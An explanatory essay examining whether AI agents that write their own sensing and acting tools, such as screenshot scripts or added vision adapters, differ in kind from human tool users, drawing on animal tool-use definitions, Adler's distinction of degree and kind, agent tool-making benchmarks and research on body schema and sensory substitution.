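# Do AI systems that build their own sensors and effectors differ in kind from human tool users?

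## What is the claim, and what would make a difference one of kind?

AI systems now write some of the programs through which they observe and act on the world, and a few have designed physical devices. This could be described as tool use, which people have practised since the Stone Age and many other animals practise too. On a rival view, such systems differ from people in kind, because a person always starts with a body and works outward from it, whereas an AI starts as something like a bare brain and makes its senses and limbs as it needs them. Which description is better depends partly on facts about AI systems and human bodies, and partly on what "different in kind" means, which philosophers and researchers of animal behaviour were debating well before AI agents existed.

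A *sensor* is a part that turns some state of the world into a signal a system can use, such as an eye or the thermometer inside a thermostat. An *effector* is a part through which a system changes the world, such as a hand, a motor or a command that deletes a file. A *tool*, loosely, is a thing someone takes up to get a job done. *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* (2005), a paper on how robots might come to use tools, distinguishes hammers and saws, which leave a lasting effect on something, from calipers and magnifying glasses, which give the user information about it. For the argument about AI, an *instrument* is a device that measures or acts where the user's own senses or limbs cannot, like a telescope or a remote gripper in a nuclear plant.

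An *agent* is an AI model that works in a loop: it acts, sees the result and acts again. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that runs its commands and returns their results. A plain chatbot asked to repair a spreadsheet will describe the repair, while an agent can open the file, change the formula and check the total. *Building your own CLI Coding Agent with Pydantic-AI*, a guide for programmers, distinguishes coding agents from chatbots by abilities of this sort, such as reading code, running tests and changing files.

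### The argument from a racing game

The claim comes from an undated post on siderite.dev, in which the blogger Siderite concludes that "the machine BUILT its own eyes because it needed to see something." Siderite had watched a demonstration in which a powerful model and its harness received a single prompt, to build a 3D car racing game, and did a reasonable job in about 19 hours. Whoever makes such a game needs to know whether the road looks like a road and whether the car turns when the player presses a key. The model had no eyes, ears or hands to check these things with, so it wrote its own aids, including testing functions and a way to capture screenshots.

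In such a loop, the model writes a piece of the game, then a second program that starts the game and saves a picture of the screen. The harness runs both and returns the picture to the model, which compares it with how the game should look and edits the code. A testing function can do similar work without pictures, for example by sending the game a key press and returning the car's new position. The screenshot program is a *self-built* sensor, meaning that the system that uses it also designed or made it, and the developers did not supply it. In this case the model both designed and made it.

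More usually, a person looks at the results for the model. In buildingbetter.tech's *I built a browser racing game in 2 nights*, the builder also had an AI model, Claude, write nearly all of a racing game, about ten thousand lines of code. But the builder raced the laps, took screenshots of whatever looked off and told Claude in plain English what was wrong. In Siderite's demonstration nobody did this, so the model had to arrange its own way to see.

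Laid out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People start with a fixed set of senses and limbs, which they can hardly remove or replace and which are part of who they are.
2. An AI starts with no senses or limbs, only a "brain".
3. The AI builds whatever sensors and effectors it needs.
4. Where people extend the body they have, an AI can replace its whole set of senses and limbs with another.

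The conclusion is that AI systems differ in kind from human tool users.

The racing game is decent evidence that an agent can build a sensor for itself, but it does not establish that the model had no way of taking in the world beforehand, and nothing in it involved trading one set of senses for another. For wholesale replacement, Siderite relies on a thought experiment about a person who swaps eyes for x-ray microscopes, hands for nanoneedles and ears for terahertz sensors. (The physicist Max Tegmark's stages of life, the last of which can redesign its own hardware, rest on a similar idea.) These premises can fail separately. If AI systems turn out to start with some senses, the premise about replacement could still hold, but the whole argument would probably then depend on it.

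Siderite anticipates the objection that this is just an extreme case of tool use, since people also built detectors for neutrinos they cannot sense and machines for weights they cannot lift. It replies that people start with hands, eyes, ears and skin "preinstalled" and that every human tool adds to these, while an AI has no such kit and builds itself "from the ground up". The reply concedes that both make tools and bases the distinction on where each starts.

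Siderite also wavers on whether the difference is one of kind or of degree. After an opening that insists on how alike language models and people are, Siderite introduces the topic as "maybe not different, but a lot more extreme", but also calls the self-built eyes a "major and definitive difference". One demonstration with an unnamed model cannot show which is right. Siderite's practical worry is that the polite surface of an AI system stays the same while the machinery beneath it keeps changing, and a difference of degree is enough to justify that worry.

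### What counts as using a tool

Whether the objector is right to call it tool use depends on what the term means. Researchers who study animals have worked hardest at defining it, and for decades their standard was a 1980 definition by Benjamin Beck, which St. Amant and Horton (2007) present and criticize in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*. For Beck, an animal uses a tool when it employs an unattached external object to change more efficiently the shape, position or state of another object, another creature or itself. The animal must hold or carry the object during use or just before, and it must be responsible for orienting the object correctly. Most of these conditions exist to exclude an awkward case. For example, a rat that presses a lever for food is not using a tool, because the lever is attached to the box.

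Robert Shumaker and colleagues updated the definition in 2011, and *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) describes that version as the main reference point today. The 2011 definition allows attached objects as long as the animal can manipulate them, and it still requires the user to hold and direct the tool.

St. Amant and Horton, two computer scientists, thought Beck's wording dealt badly with information. Their test case is a wild gorilla that used a stick to check the depth of the water she was wading through. She wasn't trying to change anything with the stick, so Beck's definition covers her only if learning the depth counts as a change in her own condition. But if "condition" is that broad, a chimpanzee that puts on a researcher's lost hat is also a tool user. St. Amant and Horton therefore redefine tool use as control over a freely manipulable external object, with the goal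 of either altering a target through a dynamic mechanical interaction or mediating the flow of information between the user and its surroundings, including other organisms.

The information branch suits software well. A screenshot program, for example, carries information from the game to the model without altering the game. St. Amant and Horton also replace Beck's rule about unattached objects with the user's degree of control, and an agent has plenty of control over a script that it can run, rewrite or delete. Calling a script an "object" does stretch the word somewhat.

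Their account also reveals a small error in the objection, which treats making a tool as using one. They count toolmaking as preparation. A carpenter who clamps the work and wraps sandpaper round a block has not begun to use a tool until the sanding starts. Likewise, the model was making a tool when it wrote its screenshot program, so its human counterpart is someone who makes instruments. If anything, this strengthens the objection, since people plainly make instruments as well as use them.

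None of these definitions is generally accepted. St. Amant admits that the revision is no simpler than Beck's definition, and wonders whether wasps have "goals". Dani and Ramsey cite a comparison of the leading definitions that found no criterion common to them all, and they report a growing literature arguing that tool use is too mixed a category to predict much about the animals in it. The 2011 version also classifies some cases oddly. It counts hunting with a spear or a bow as tool use, but hunting with a rifle as "construction", alongside nest building, because the shooter does not directly handle the bullet. A screenshot program that runs unattended once the agent has started it might well count as construction too.

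The definitions by Beck, by Shumaker, and by St. Amant and Horton each require something external, which presupposes a body. Jane Goodall's early definition made this explicit by describing a tool as an external object that serves as "a functional extension of mouth or beak, hand or claw". Dani and Ramsey explain that the requirement excludes body parts such as hands and beaks because animals use them to manipulate tools. St. Amant and Horton place the boundary roughly at the skin for most animals. The requirement also applies to robots. The staged test of tool-using intelligence in *Tool Use for Autonomous Agents* starts with what the subject can physically do unaided, because its simple tools extend exactly those abilities.

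Whether an AI agent that builds its own sensors and effectors differs in kind from a human tool user depends largely on where the agent ends, a question that doesn't arise for a gorilla. If the user is the trained model alone, the harness and the screenshot program are both tools, the first made by the developers and the second by the model. If the user is the model together with its harness, the power to run commands is something like a hand, and the screenshot program is a tool in that hand, much as a telescope is for an astronomer. Siderite needs a more unusual boundary, one that grows to include the screenshot program as soon as the model has written it, so that the program counts as an eye. That may be defensible, but if the same boundary applied to people, it would include any telescope they built, and there would be no contrast between extending a body and building one.

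### Degree, threshold and make-up

The American philosopher Mortimer Adler thought that people who use the words "degree" and "kind" every day seldom understand them. In *The Question About Man* (2011), the reissued first chapter of a 1967 book, he names three basic ways two things can differ: in degree, superficially in kind, and radically in kind.

In a later book, *Intellect*, Adler (2020) writes that two runways differ in degree if one is longer, while a triangle and a circle differ in kind because only the triangle has angles. Ice, water and steam differ in kind only superficially, because a difference of degree in the motion of their molecules explains the change from one to the next. A difference in kind is radical if no underlying difference of degree explains it. Humanity is the only example of a radical difference in nature that Adler is prepared to defend. He offers no others because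 he thinks someone would probably find an underlying difference of degree.

Judith Economos states the scheme more formally in *Identity and "The Difference"* (1968), a RAND Corporation paper on Adler's book. Let P be a property that comes in degrees, and Q a property that a thing either has or lacks.

- Two things differ in degree when both have P and one has more of it.
- They differ in kind when one has Q and the other does not.
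- The difference in kind is superficial when one thing's P lies above some threshold, the other's lies below it, and this suffices to explain why only one of them has Q.
- It is radical when no threshold of that sort suffices, even if some amount of P is necessary.

Adler also allows for a merely apparent difference in kind, which is a large difference in degree where intermediate cases are possible but none are available.

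"Superficial" is a technical term here and does not mean slight. People can walk on ice but not on water, and the molecular explanation of that difference does not make it matter less in practice. Similarly, if AI systems differed from human tool users only superficially in kind, the practical consequences could still be very large.

The dispute over human and animal tools illustrates the scheme. In 1875 Colonel A. Lane Fox, president of the Anthropological Institute, asked an audience who had ever seen one of the lower animals construct a tool and use it. *How Jane Changed Science Forever* (Wallauer, 2019) quotes the speech. In 1960 Goodall watched chimpanzees in Tanzania make and use tools. Her patron Louis Leakey cabled back, as Zimmer (2010) recounts: "Now we must redefine 'tool,' redefine 'man,' or accept chimpanzees as humans." A difference in kind requires that the other side have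 none of the property at all, so a single good counterexample, in this case one species, refutes the claim.

How firmly scientists had held the older view is debatable. Segal, whose criticisms appear in an article from Pitzer College, contends that Goodall misrepresented the earlier consensus when she called tool-making an accepted part of the definition of man, and that she missed a fundamental difference between chimpanzee and human tools. Six years after Goodall's observation, Adler (1966), in *Mortimer Adler lectures; Man and brute, part 1*, found that several leading evolutionists listed tool-making as a uniquely human trait, though a minority dissented. Language with sentences was the only trait on which he could find no dissent.

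The same lecture describes a disagreement that bears on AI. Scientists who studied human evolution looked mainly at products, such as tools and the remains of fires, and concluded that people differ from apes in kind. They considered this difference superficial because they attributed it to a brain that had passed a critical threshold of size and complexity. Psychologists who compared learning and problem-solving in the laboratory concluded, with few exceptions, that the difference was one of degree. Adler thought the two groups disagreed at least partly because they chose to look at different evidence. People who look at what an AI agent produces in 19 hours could easily disagree in the same way with people who look at each step it took.

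Later writers have drawn the boundary between people and other animals in different places. In *Intellect*, Adler accepts that other animals may use rudimentary tools but holds that only people make machines. Heersmink (2022), in *Human uniqueness in using tools and artifacts*, finds that animals use every broad type of artifact that people do, including perceptual ones (a spider senses its prey through its web), and calls the difference in use one of degree. But Heersmink calls people's ability to improve their tools and pass the improvements down through generations a difference in kind. The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different properties, so we can't say whether people differ in kind from apes as tool users without specifying which property we mean.

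Economos makes the related objection that, as Adler applies the idea, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. The idea of radical difference has a worse problem. Any physical object has a position in space and time that no other object shares, so everything would differ radically from everything else. Economos thinks restricting which properties count would probably fix this, but she suspects that differences in kind depend a good deal on the model one uses to describe things.

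### Five tests

Adler called the question about humanity "mixed", meaning that neither philosophers nor scientists can settle it alone. Siderite's claim is mixed in the same way, and it can be divided into smaller questions that evidence can help answer.

1. Where does the user stop and the tool begin? Whatever rule draws the line for an AI agent has to draw it for a person too. If the agent's screenshot program is an eye, there must be a reason why the astronomer's telescope is not.
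2. What exactly does one side have that the other lacks entirely? The property has to bear on sensing or acting, and it has to be the all-or-nothing sort. "Makes its own instruments" fails at once, because people make theirs. "Starts with no senses" has the right form, if it is true.
3. Are there cases in between? A person who has exchanged one sense for another, or an AI system that cannot change its inputs, would suggest that the gap is only apparent.
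4. If a gap survives, does a threshold explain it? The time and cost of replacing a sensor come in degrees. If replacement becomes cheap enough, behaviour might change as abruptly as water does at freezing point, and the difference in kind would be superficial.
5. Is there anything that no threshold explains? The theorist Peter Cariani's account of self-constructed sensors offers one candidate, a basic distinction that a system could never reach by combining those it already has. A radical difference would require that one side can acquire such things and the other cannot.

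Evidence on these questions will be stronger in one direction than the other. In his 1967 lecture *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes*, Adler (2007) took up Descartes's challenge to build a machine that converses as people do. Adler argued that success would show decisively that matter can think and that people differ only superficially in kind from the rest of nature, whereas repeated failure would only make the opposite view more probable. Large language models are the sort of machine he had in mind, so anyone who accepts his test should hesitate to claim that they differ radically from people. The same caution applies to self-built senses. One person who changed senses as freely as an agent changes programs would refute the claim that people can only extend the senses they were born with, while a long search that found nobody would make the claim only a little more likely.

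## Do AI systems start without senses and limbs?

Siderite's argument depends on an AI starting as a bare "brain", but most leading models do not start that way. A model's *native interface* is the set of inputs and outputs its developers train it to handle. Claude Opus 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, takes in text and images and produces text, according to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Qwen3-Omni, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also takes in sound and video. GLM-5.2, another large Chinese model, takes in only text, which makes it among the closest to a bare brain of the models in current use.

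### What goes in and what comes out

A language model works on lists of numbers. Software first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its *embedding*. The model uses these lists to predict the next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Pictures have to reach the model in the same format. *GLM 5.2 With Vision*, by engineers at Baseten, which runs AI models for customers, describes the usual arrangement. A first layer cuts the picture into patches. An *encoder*, a smaller neural network trained on images, turns the patches into numbers that capture what they show. A *projector* converts those numbers into the language model's embedding format, and the language model handles them as if they were tokens. These parts are tiny, making up about 0.04% of Kimi K2.6, another Chinese model. Some newer models have no separate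 encoder, and the language model extracts the visual meaning itself, as Hugging Face's *Train Your Own Encoder-Free VLM in $100* explains.

Image input has limits. Anthropic's models divide a picture into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels and count each block as one visual token, so a screenshot of 1,280 by 720 pixels takes 46 × 26 = 1,196 tokens. On its standard tier, Anthropic shrinks any image that has a side longer than 1,568 pixels or needs more than 1,568 visual tokens, and small details may be lost. The model receives only the first frame of an animation. OpenAI doesn't allow animated images, but it accepts up to 1,500 still images in one request.

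The model outputs text, which changes nothing until the harness runs the commands in it. Since one command can start a program or delete a folder, the text and the harness together make a versatile effector.

The harness also affects what input an agent can use. *Teaching creatures to see*, Moretti's post on a small project's blog, describes agents that could write code and browse the web but could do nothing with an image, because their harness had no way to send an image file to a model that could read it. The developers fixed this by adding one tool that sent the file to Anthropic's image interface. Before that, a screenshot program would have been little use to the agents unless they had found their own way to call a model that could read images.

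### How a screenshot reaches the model

Siderite does not describe the steps in the racing game demonstration, but a coding agent would typically do something like the following. Suppose the game runs in a browser, and the agent has to check whether the car stays on the road in the first bend.

| Step | What happens | Who made this link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model writes a script that opens the game, holds down the right arrow key for a second and saves a picture | The agent |
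| 2 | The harness recognizes a command in the model's text and runs the script | The developers |
| 3 | The script steers the browser through an automation library such as Playwright | Other programmers |
| 4 | The browser draws the game, and the script saves the image to a file | Other programmers made the browser; the agent made the game and chose the moment |
| 5 | The harness attaches the file to the model's next input | The developers |
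| 6 | The encoder and projector turn patches of the image into embeddings | The developers |
| 7 | The model notices that the car has gone through a barrier and writes a correction | The agent, using abilities that the developers trained |
| 8 | The harness saves the corrected code, and the loop starts again | The developers |

The model built only the game and the script that takes screenshots of it. The script is useful because it determines what the model sees and when, and it can get around some limits of the image input. A model that accepts only still images can't watch the car turn, but its script can save one picture before the key press and another after it, or print the car's position as numbers instead. The script can't make the encoder any better at telling a kerb from a shadow.

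The steps also show a conflict between two of Siderite's premises, that an AI starts with no senses or limbs and that it builds whatever ones it needs. An AI must already have some sense or limb to start building others. A model with no effector could not have run the script, and a model with no image input would have gained nothing from the picture. A text-only model could still have used the printed position, but only through its text input.

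Looking at the running game helps. *GameDevBench* (2026), which tests agents on 333 game development tasks drawn from tutorials, reports that image and video feedback raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 41.1% to 52.0%. The researchers supplied that feedback. Siderite attributes the self-built eyes to need, but need alone doesn't seem to be enough. *GoldiBench* (2026) asked agents to edit material in professional software until it matched a target, and let them inspect their result up to four times. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 stopped after the first look in at least 99.8% of attempts, usually with a visible error remaining. When the researchers made them use all four rounds, Opus 5.5's pass rate rose from 13% to 30% and GPT-6.1's from 19% to 50%.

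Still images may also show some faults better than others. *GameAnything* (2026) had nine coding agents add content to existing games, and every agent scored higher on producing the requested content than on making it work and play properly. This may be because a single screenshot can show whether a car is there, but judging how it drives takes a sequence of actions. It could equally be because getting the content to work is harder to program.

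### Adding a new kind of input

Because GLM-5.2 had no image input, it makes a good example of what adding one involves. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, borrowed the image encoder from Kimi K2.6 and trained a new projector to connect it to GLM-5.2. In their notation, the encoder E turns an image x into a set of patch vectors, V = E(x). The projector P converts each vector into GLM's embedding format, which gives Z = P(V). The language model f then receives Z together with the embedded question q, and assigns a probability to each possible answer a:

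p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)])

Training adjusts only the projector, P, which has about 50 million parameters, and leaves the encoder's roughly 400 million and GLM's 743 billion unchanged. P learned first from 131,072 conversations about images, and then by trial and error on maths problems that the model could read only as pictures.

To measure what the images contributed, Lee and colleagues also asked the test questions without them. On MMMU-Pro, a test of image-based questions from many academic subjects, GLM-5.2 got 42.3% right without the images and 56.8% with them. This check matters because language models can guess well without seeing the images. In *Training a Qwen 3-8B Vision Bridge*, ryan-goodfire added vision to a smaller model, which scored 44.6% on a related test with the images and 43.0% without them.

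GLM's new sense was also uneven. The projector had been trained only on single images, and GLM gained less than two percentage points on questions that involve comparing several. When it received images, 44.5% of its replies to those questions contained no readable answer, compared with 1.7% when it received none.

Lee and colleagues then examined the model's internals to find which part was responsible for its vision. A simple classifier could already separate an object from its background in the projector's output, and GLM's 78 layers improved on that very little. They conclude that the concepts come from the vision side and that GLM translates them into its own vocabulary. This translation extends well beyond the training examples. Baseten's engineers found that GLM named Stephen Hawking from a photograph 26% of the time, although his name was not in the data they had used to add vision.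 GLM had presumably learned about Hawking from text, and the projector connected his photograph to that information.

The method also works for inputs other than flat pictures. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) used it to add three-dimensional objects, and found that retraining the language model at the same time damaged its existing abilities. For kinds of data too scarce for ordinary training, *Sample-efficient Integration of New Modalities into Large Language Models* (2025) uses another network to generate adjustments to the projector from a few examples.

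An agent can instead convert a reading into a form the model already accepts. If the model has no audio input, an agent with a microphone could draw the sound as a spectrogram, a chart of pitch against time, for the model to look at. It could also have a program list the loudest frequencies as text. Either would take minutes and leave the model unchanged, but the model would get only the information the conversion kept, and the spectrogram would help only if the model could read it.

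*RemoteEvolver* (2026) automates a version of this for agents that analyse satellite images. When a task needs perception that the agent's tools can't provide, the agent finds a suitable pretrained model in an open repository and adds it to its toolset, which avoids retraining the agent. The agent chooses and installs the perception model but gets it ready-made, so the model is not self-built in the full sense. The screenshot program is a conversion too, since it turns the state of a game into an ordinary picture.

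### Has any agent attached a new input to itself?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an agent that trained an encoder and attached it to itself, though several projects have come close.

In *MMPostTrainBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) told six AI agents to improve how another model, Qwen3-Omni, handled images, sound and video. Each run had eight graphics processors and up to 24 hours. Slightly over half of the average results were worse than the original model's, and the most successful agent gained only 0.73 percentage points across the eight tasks. Video was particularly hard, and one agent lowered the score on a video test by 11 points. Qwen3-Omni could already see and hear before the agents started, and none of the agents was working on itself.

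An agent did better on a narrower job at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It chose the training data for a small vision-language model, which then scored 62.8% on average, compared with 58.8% for the best human-made selection. But people had fixed the model and the training code in advance.

*Thinking in Silico*, the notes to an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes the closest case to an AI system building its own encoder. In a one-day hackathon, staff at the AI research company Goodfire used its research agent, Silico, to produce an audio encoder that was state of the art for its size. Silico itself runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, to which outsiders cannot attach new parts.

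*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports the most direct changes to a model. An agent wrote new components into the layers of small language models without training them. The additions raised one model's score on a set of reasoning tests from 19.95 to 41.05 and enabled it to multiply numbers of up to 20 digits exactly. Here too the agent altered another model, and it added skills rather than senses.

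In principle, an agent could use this method on itself. If it ran on an open model, it could download an encoder, train a projector for a copy of itself and have the harness restart it with the new part in place. Judging by the results of Liu and colleagues, current agents might well do this badly, although improving a capable model is a different problem from adding an input where there was none. No agent had done it as of late 2026, but that could change quite soon. For now, nearly all the evidence for self-built senses concerns software that feeds an input the developers provided.

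### When agents write their own tools

Agents routinely write software of this sort. In 2023, *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* had models write reusable tools, and Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, wrote programs and refined them by running them. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes both as part of a shift away from models that could only call a fixed set of tools.

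How often agents write their own tools depends on the setting. *CUAWright* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a workspace for its own programs while it carried out office-style tasks on a computer. The agent saved 776 programs in total, with at least one in 84.8% of tasks, and ran about a quarter of them more than once. In one task it had to find medical records among a user's files, so it wrote a tool that combined all the image files into a single picture and read them at once. The agent in *OpenSage* (2026) created only 39 tools over 300 security tasks. Some of these were *fuzzers*, programs that feed other software many odd inputs to make it crash.

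In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of whether this helps. They started with an agent of about 100 lines of code that could only run commands in bash, a standard text interface to the computer. They told it that it could write its own tools, and after every step asked it to consider whether a new one would help. On 50 software repair problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate was 62% without tool-making and 76% with it. One of its tools printed the contents of binary library catalogue records in readable form, so it is as clearly a self-built sensor as the screenshot program.

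The 14-point gain may somewhat overstate the benefit of making tools. Over the full set of 500 problems, the gain was 4.8 points. An agent that was allowed to make tools but did not get the repeated question reached only 64%, and the study did not test an agent that paused to reflect but made no tools. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the pauses. Weak models also did worse with tool-making. GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop.

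Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *The Tool Illusion*. They gave five models the same web tasks with and without extra tools, some written by people and some by AI models. Human-written tools helped every model, and GPT-5's score on one set of tasks rose from 36.5% to 49.9%. Model-written tools reliably helped only models that were clearly weaker than the one that had written them. GPT-5-mini gained almost nothing from its own tools, and many of the tools in one collection went unused. Lou and colleagues describe this as passing ability from strong models to weak ones, which would leave little benefit for an agent that makes its own tools.

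Other researchers have studied *skills*, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent consults as it works. In *SkillsBench* (2026), an agent wrote skills in one session and used them in a fresh one, and it scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Human-made skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit from model-written skills across 56 tasks. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) found a significant benefit, but human-made skills still worked better. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent revised its skills repeatedly, and they overtook the human-made ones.

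| Test | Nothing extra | Written by the same AI model | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 50 problems | 62.0% | 76.0% | – |
| Xia and colleagues, GPT-5-Nano, same problems | 44.0% | 14.0% | – |
| Lou and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, web tasks | 46.2% | 46.0% | – |
| *Skill∞*, GPT-6 Luna, skills written once | 45.5% | 42.9% | 56.4% |
| *Skill∞*, GPT-6 Luna, skills revised repeatedly | 45.5% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

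The tests use different models and tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, much of the disagreement seems to come from when the agent builds the tool or skill. Agents tend to do poorly when they have to write it in advance and get it right the first time. *Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the strongest models tested struggled with this. The gains come when an agent can try a tool, see how it fails and change it, which is roughly what happened with the racing game.

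None of these figures measures the effect of sensing alone. Most of the tools search or edit files, and a better editing tool is an improved effector. A model's use of a visual tool also doesn't prove that it needed one. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) tested agents trained to use tools on image problems, and found that they often did about as well with the tools switched off. Many of their tool calls had only confirmed what they could already work out.

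### Is the native interface too general to count as a body?

A defender of Siderite could accept all this and reply that text and images are a very general interface, and that a system with such an interface is closer to having no fixed body than to having one. A hand has a particular shape and strength, whereas text can carry any sensor reading that a computer can store, and a command line can start any program on the machine, including one that controls a motor.

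This has some support on the output side. The agent that Xia and colleagues built from bash alone scored 45.8% on a harder set of repair problems, against 43.6% for a rival with nearly 7,000 lines of hand-made code. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared bash alone with a full set of ready-made tools, and found that all four models went back to patch the same file less often when they had only bash. One system, described in Yang You's *The Trinity* (2026), even evolves its own harness modules, and gains an average of 26 points on 18 tests it had not practised on. If an agent can rewrite the software that runs its commands, the developers' share of the steps in the screenshot example could shrink.

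The input side is less flexible. Any measurement can become a picture, but the model still has to detect the difference that matters. In *GoldiBench*, the open models could not judge from one look at the images how strong an edit should be, even with a map of exactly where the two pictures differed. Extra pictures don't always help either. GLM-5.2 gave unreadable answers to questions about several images. Human vision is limited in a similar way, because people can look at a chart of anything but can't see detail finer than the retina can resolve.

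More importantly, the developers gave the agent an interface that accepts any picture and can issue any command, which helps to explain why it could make its screenshot program so easily. An interface that general is a lot to start with, so its generality doesn't support the claim that the agent began without senses and limbs.

Siderite's premise has a more defensible version. Strictly speaking, an image encoder is not a sensor, because it only receives a file that something else has made. In that respect it is more like the visual part of a brain than an eye, and the screenshot program acts as the eye by supplying it with pictures. In this version of the premise, an AI starts with inputs and outputs that are connected to nothing in particular, and it can often choose what to connect them to. That is true of many current agents, within the access their harness allows. But it is a much weaker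 claim than starting with no senses, and it distinguishes AI systems from people only if the human brain is tied to the particular eyes and hands it was born with.

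## Is the human body a fixed set of tools?

People can add a good deal to the body they were born with, nearly always through nerves that already had another function. Researchers found this by giving people and monkeys long tools, substitute senses, senses their species never had, and extra limbs. These experiments are a fairly direct test of Siderite's first premise, which is roughly that the human brain can work only with the eyes and hands it was born with. If that were true, an AI that chooses what to connect to its inputs would look unlike a person.

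### Rakes, sticks and the body schema

People duck under a low branch without working out how tall they are. Neuroscientists explain this by the *body schema*, which the philosopher Andy Clark defines in *Re-Inventing Ourselves* (2007) as a set of unconscious neural settings that represent the body by what it can do, such as how far it can reach. The *body image*, by contrast, is a person's conscious picture of their body. The schema has to change as a child grows, so Clark thinks fixing it permanently would be poor design. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer recall a 1911 lecture in which Henry Head and Gordon Holmes suggested that the schema could include objects too, even the feather on a woman's hat.

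The best-known evidence for this comes from Atsushi Iriki and colleagues, who trained two Japanese macaques to pull in food with a hand-held rake. These monkeys do not normally use tools in the wild. The training took two weeks, according to Iriki's later review, *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*. The researchers then recorded from single neurons in the parietal cortex, a region towards the back of the brain that combines touch and vision. Some neurons there respond both to a touch on the hand and to the sight of something near it. To find out how near the object had to be, the researchers moved bits of food towards the hand and away again, and noted where a neuron started to fire.

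After about five minutes of raking, some of these neurons responded to food anywhere along the length of the rake. Holding the rake without using it had no such effect. *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture* points out that the expansion also faded once the monkey went back to using its hand. Iriki concluded that the monkey's schema of its forearm had come to include the rake. Learning to use the rake may also alter the brain's structure. *Secondary somatosensory cortex of primates* describes scans of three macaques whose grey matter grew by up to 17% in places during rake training. The earliest changes appeared after one week.

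Clark cites human patients with *neglect*, who fail to notice things in part of the space around them. When they reached with a stick, their neglect spread to the area the stick could reach. This could hardly have been a deliberate strategy, since using the stick made them notice less.

Makin and Krakauer think the rake study shows much less than people suppose. Neurons of this type are rare in the area Iriki recorded from, at about 6% in one report. They stopped responding when the researchers replaced the food with an inedible object, so they may have been responding to the expectation of food. The researchers immobilized the monkey's hand but did not record small muscle responses, which could also have driven the neurons. They also did not measure precisely how far the responsive area had grown, although the theory predicts it should match the reach of the rake. The measure is also indirect,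 because it concerns the space around the hand, and a change there could reflect attention or arousal.

A more direct approach is to compare how the brain represents a tool with how it represents a hand. In *Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations of Hands*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2021) studied London litter pickers, who spend hours a week grasping rubbish with a long-handled gripper. They screened 52 volunteers and scanned seven experts and 12 novices as they watched videos of a hand, a gripper or a pair of tongs grasping things. They then compared the brain's activity patterns for each in a visual area that responds to both hands and tools. The patterns for the gripper and the hand were further apart in the experts than in the novices, and the result held for five of the seven experts individually. If experts absorbed the tool into the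 body, the two patterns should have been closer together in the experts.

Experts also distinguished hands more sharply from tongs, although they had not been selected for using tongs. The change may therefore be in how they represent grasping tools in general, or in how they represent the hand. Makin and Krakauer report a similar pattern in 32 people who use artificial hands. These users' brains represented two types of prosthesis as more like each other and less like a hand than other people's brains did.

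However, the litter pickers only watched videos of a tool, and the videos did not activate the main brain areas for touch and movement. Schone and colleagues accept that a different pattern might appear during tool use. Both sets of findings could be right, because a driver can easily judge the width of a car and still see it as nothing like a body. The evidence for both is thin, coming from two monkeys and seven litter pickers. People's sense of their reach probably adjusts quickly, but years of practice with a tool probably do not make the brain treat it as a hand.

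### Seeing through the skin

Exchanging one sense for another would challenge the idea that the human body is a fixed set of tools more than extending a person's reach does. *Sensory substitution*, which delivers through one sense the information that another normally supplies, comes closest to this. The American neuroscientist Paul Bach-y-Rita started work on it in 1964, hoping to let blind people perceive pictures by touch. *Navigation Systems for the Blind and Visually Impaired* describes the first device, which turned a camera's image into vibrations on the skin through a grid of 20 by 20 points. Blind and blindfolded people learned to tell the position, size, shape and number of objects and to follow moving ones, though it took a long time.

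Clark reports that users at first felt only a tingling on their backs. After wearing the grid during activities such as walking and eating, they began to report rough, almost visual impressions of things looming up, and they ducked when a ball came at their heads. In one test, users batted a ball as it rolled off a table, with over 95% accuracy.

They seem to have learned this by moving the camera themselves, which let the brain compare each movement with the resulting change on the skin. Once trained, they could still use the device when they held the camera in a hand instead of wearing it on the head, or when the grid was moved to another part of the body. They did not experience an itch under the grid as something they saw.

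Later devices are smaller. BrainPort, which is on the market, stimulates the tongue with weak electric currents. Another device, for leprosy patients who have lost feeling in their hands, is a glove full of touch sensors that sends signals to a disc on the forehead. Patients soon report feeling the touch at their fingertips. Clark suggests this is because they control the sensors by moving the hand.

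Deroy and Auvray (2012), however, argue in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears* that using such devices is closer to reading than to perceiving through a new channel. A reader sees the shapes of letters and has learned to get language from them. Reading greatly extends what sight can do, but it is a skill built on sight, and we don't say that a child who learns to read has gained a sense. They also point out that after decades of work, the devices have not produced the "seeing with the skin" that their developers promised.

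Much of Clark's evidence fits either account. Fluent readers also go straight from the marks to the meaning, cope with an unfamiliar typeface, and don't mistake a smudge for a letter. The ducking is harder to explain as reading because it looks instinctive, although people perform many practised skills just as fast. On either account, the users learn about distant objects through the skin, which ordinary touch can't do. But if they are reading, they have extended touch, which is what Siderite says people do.

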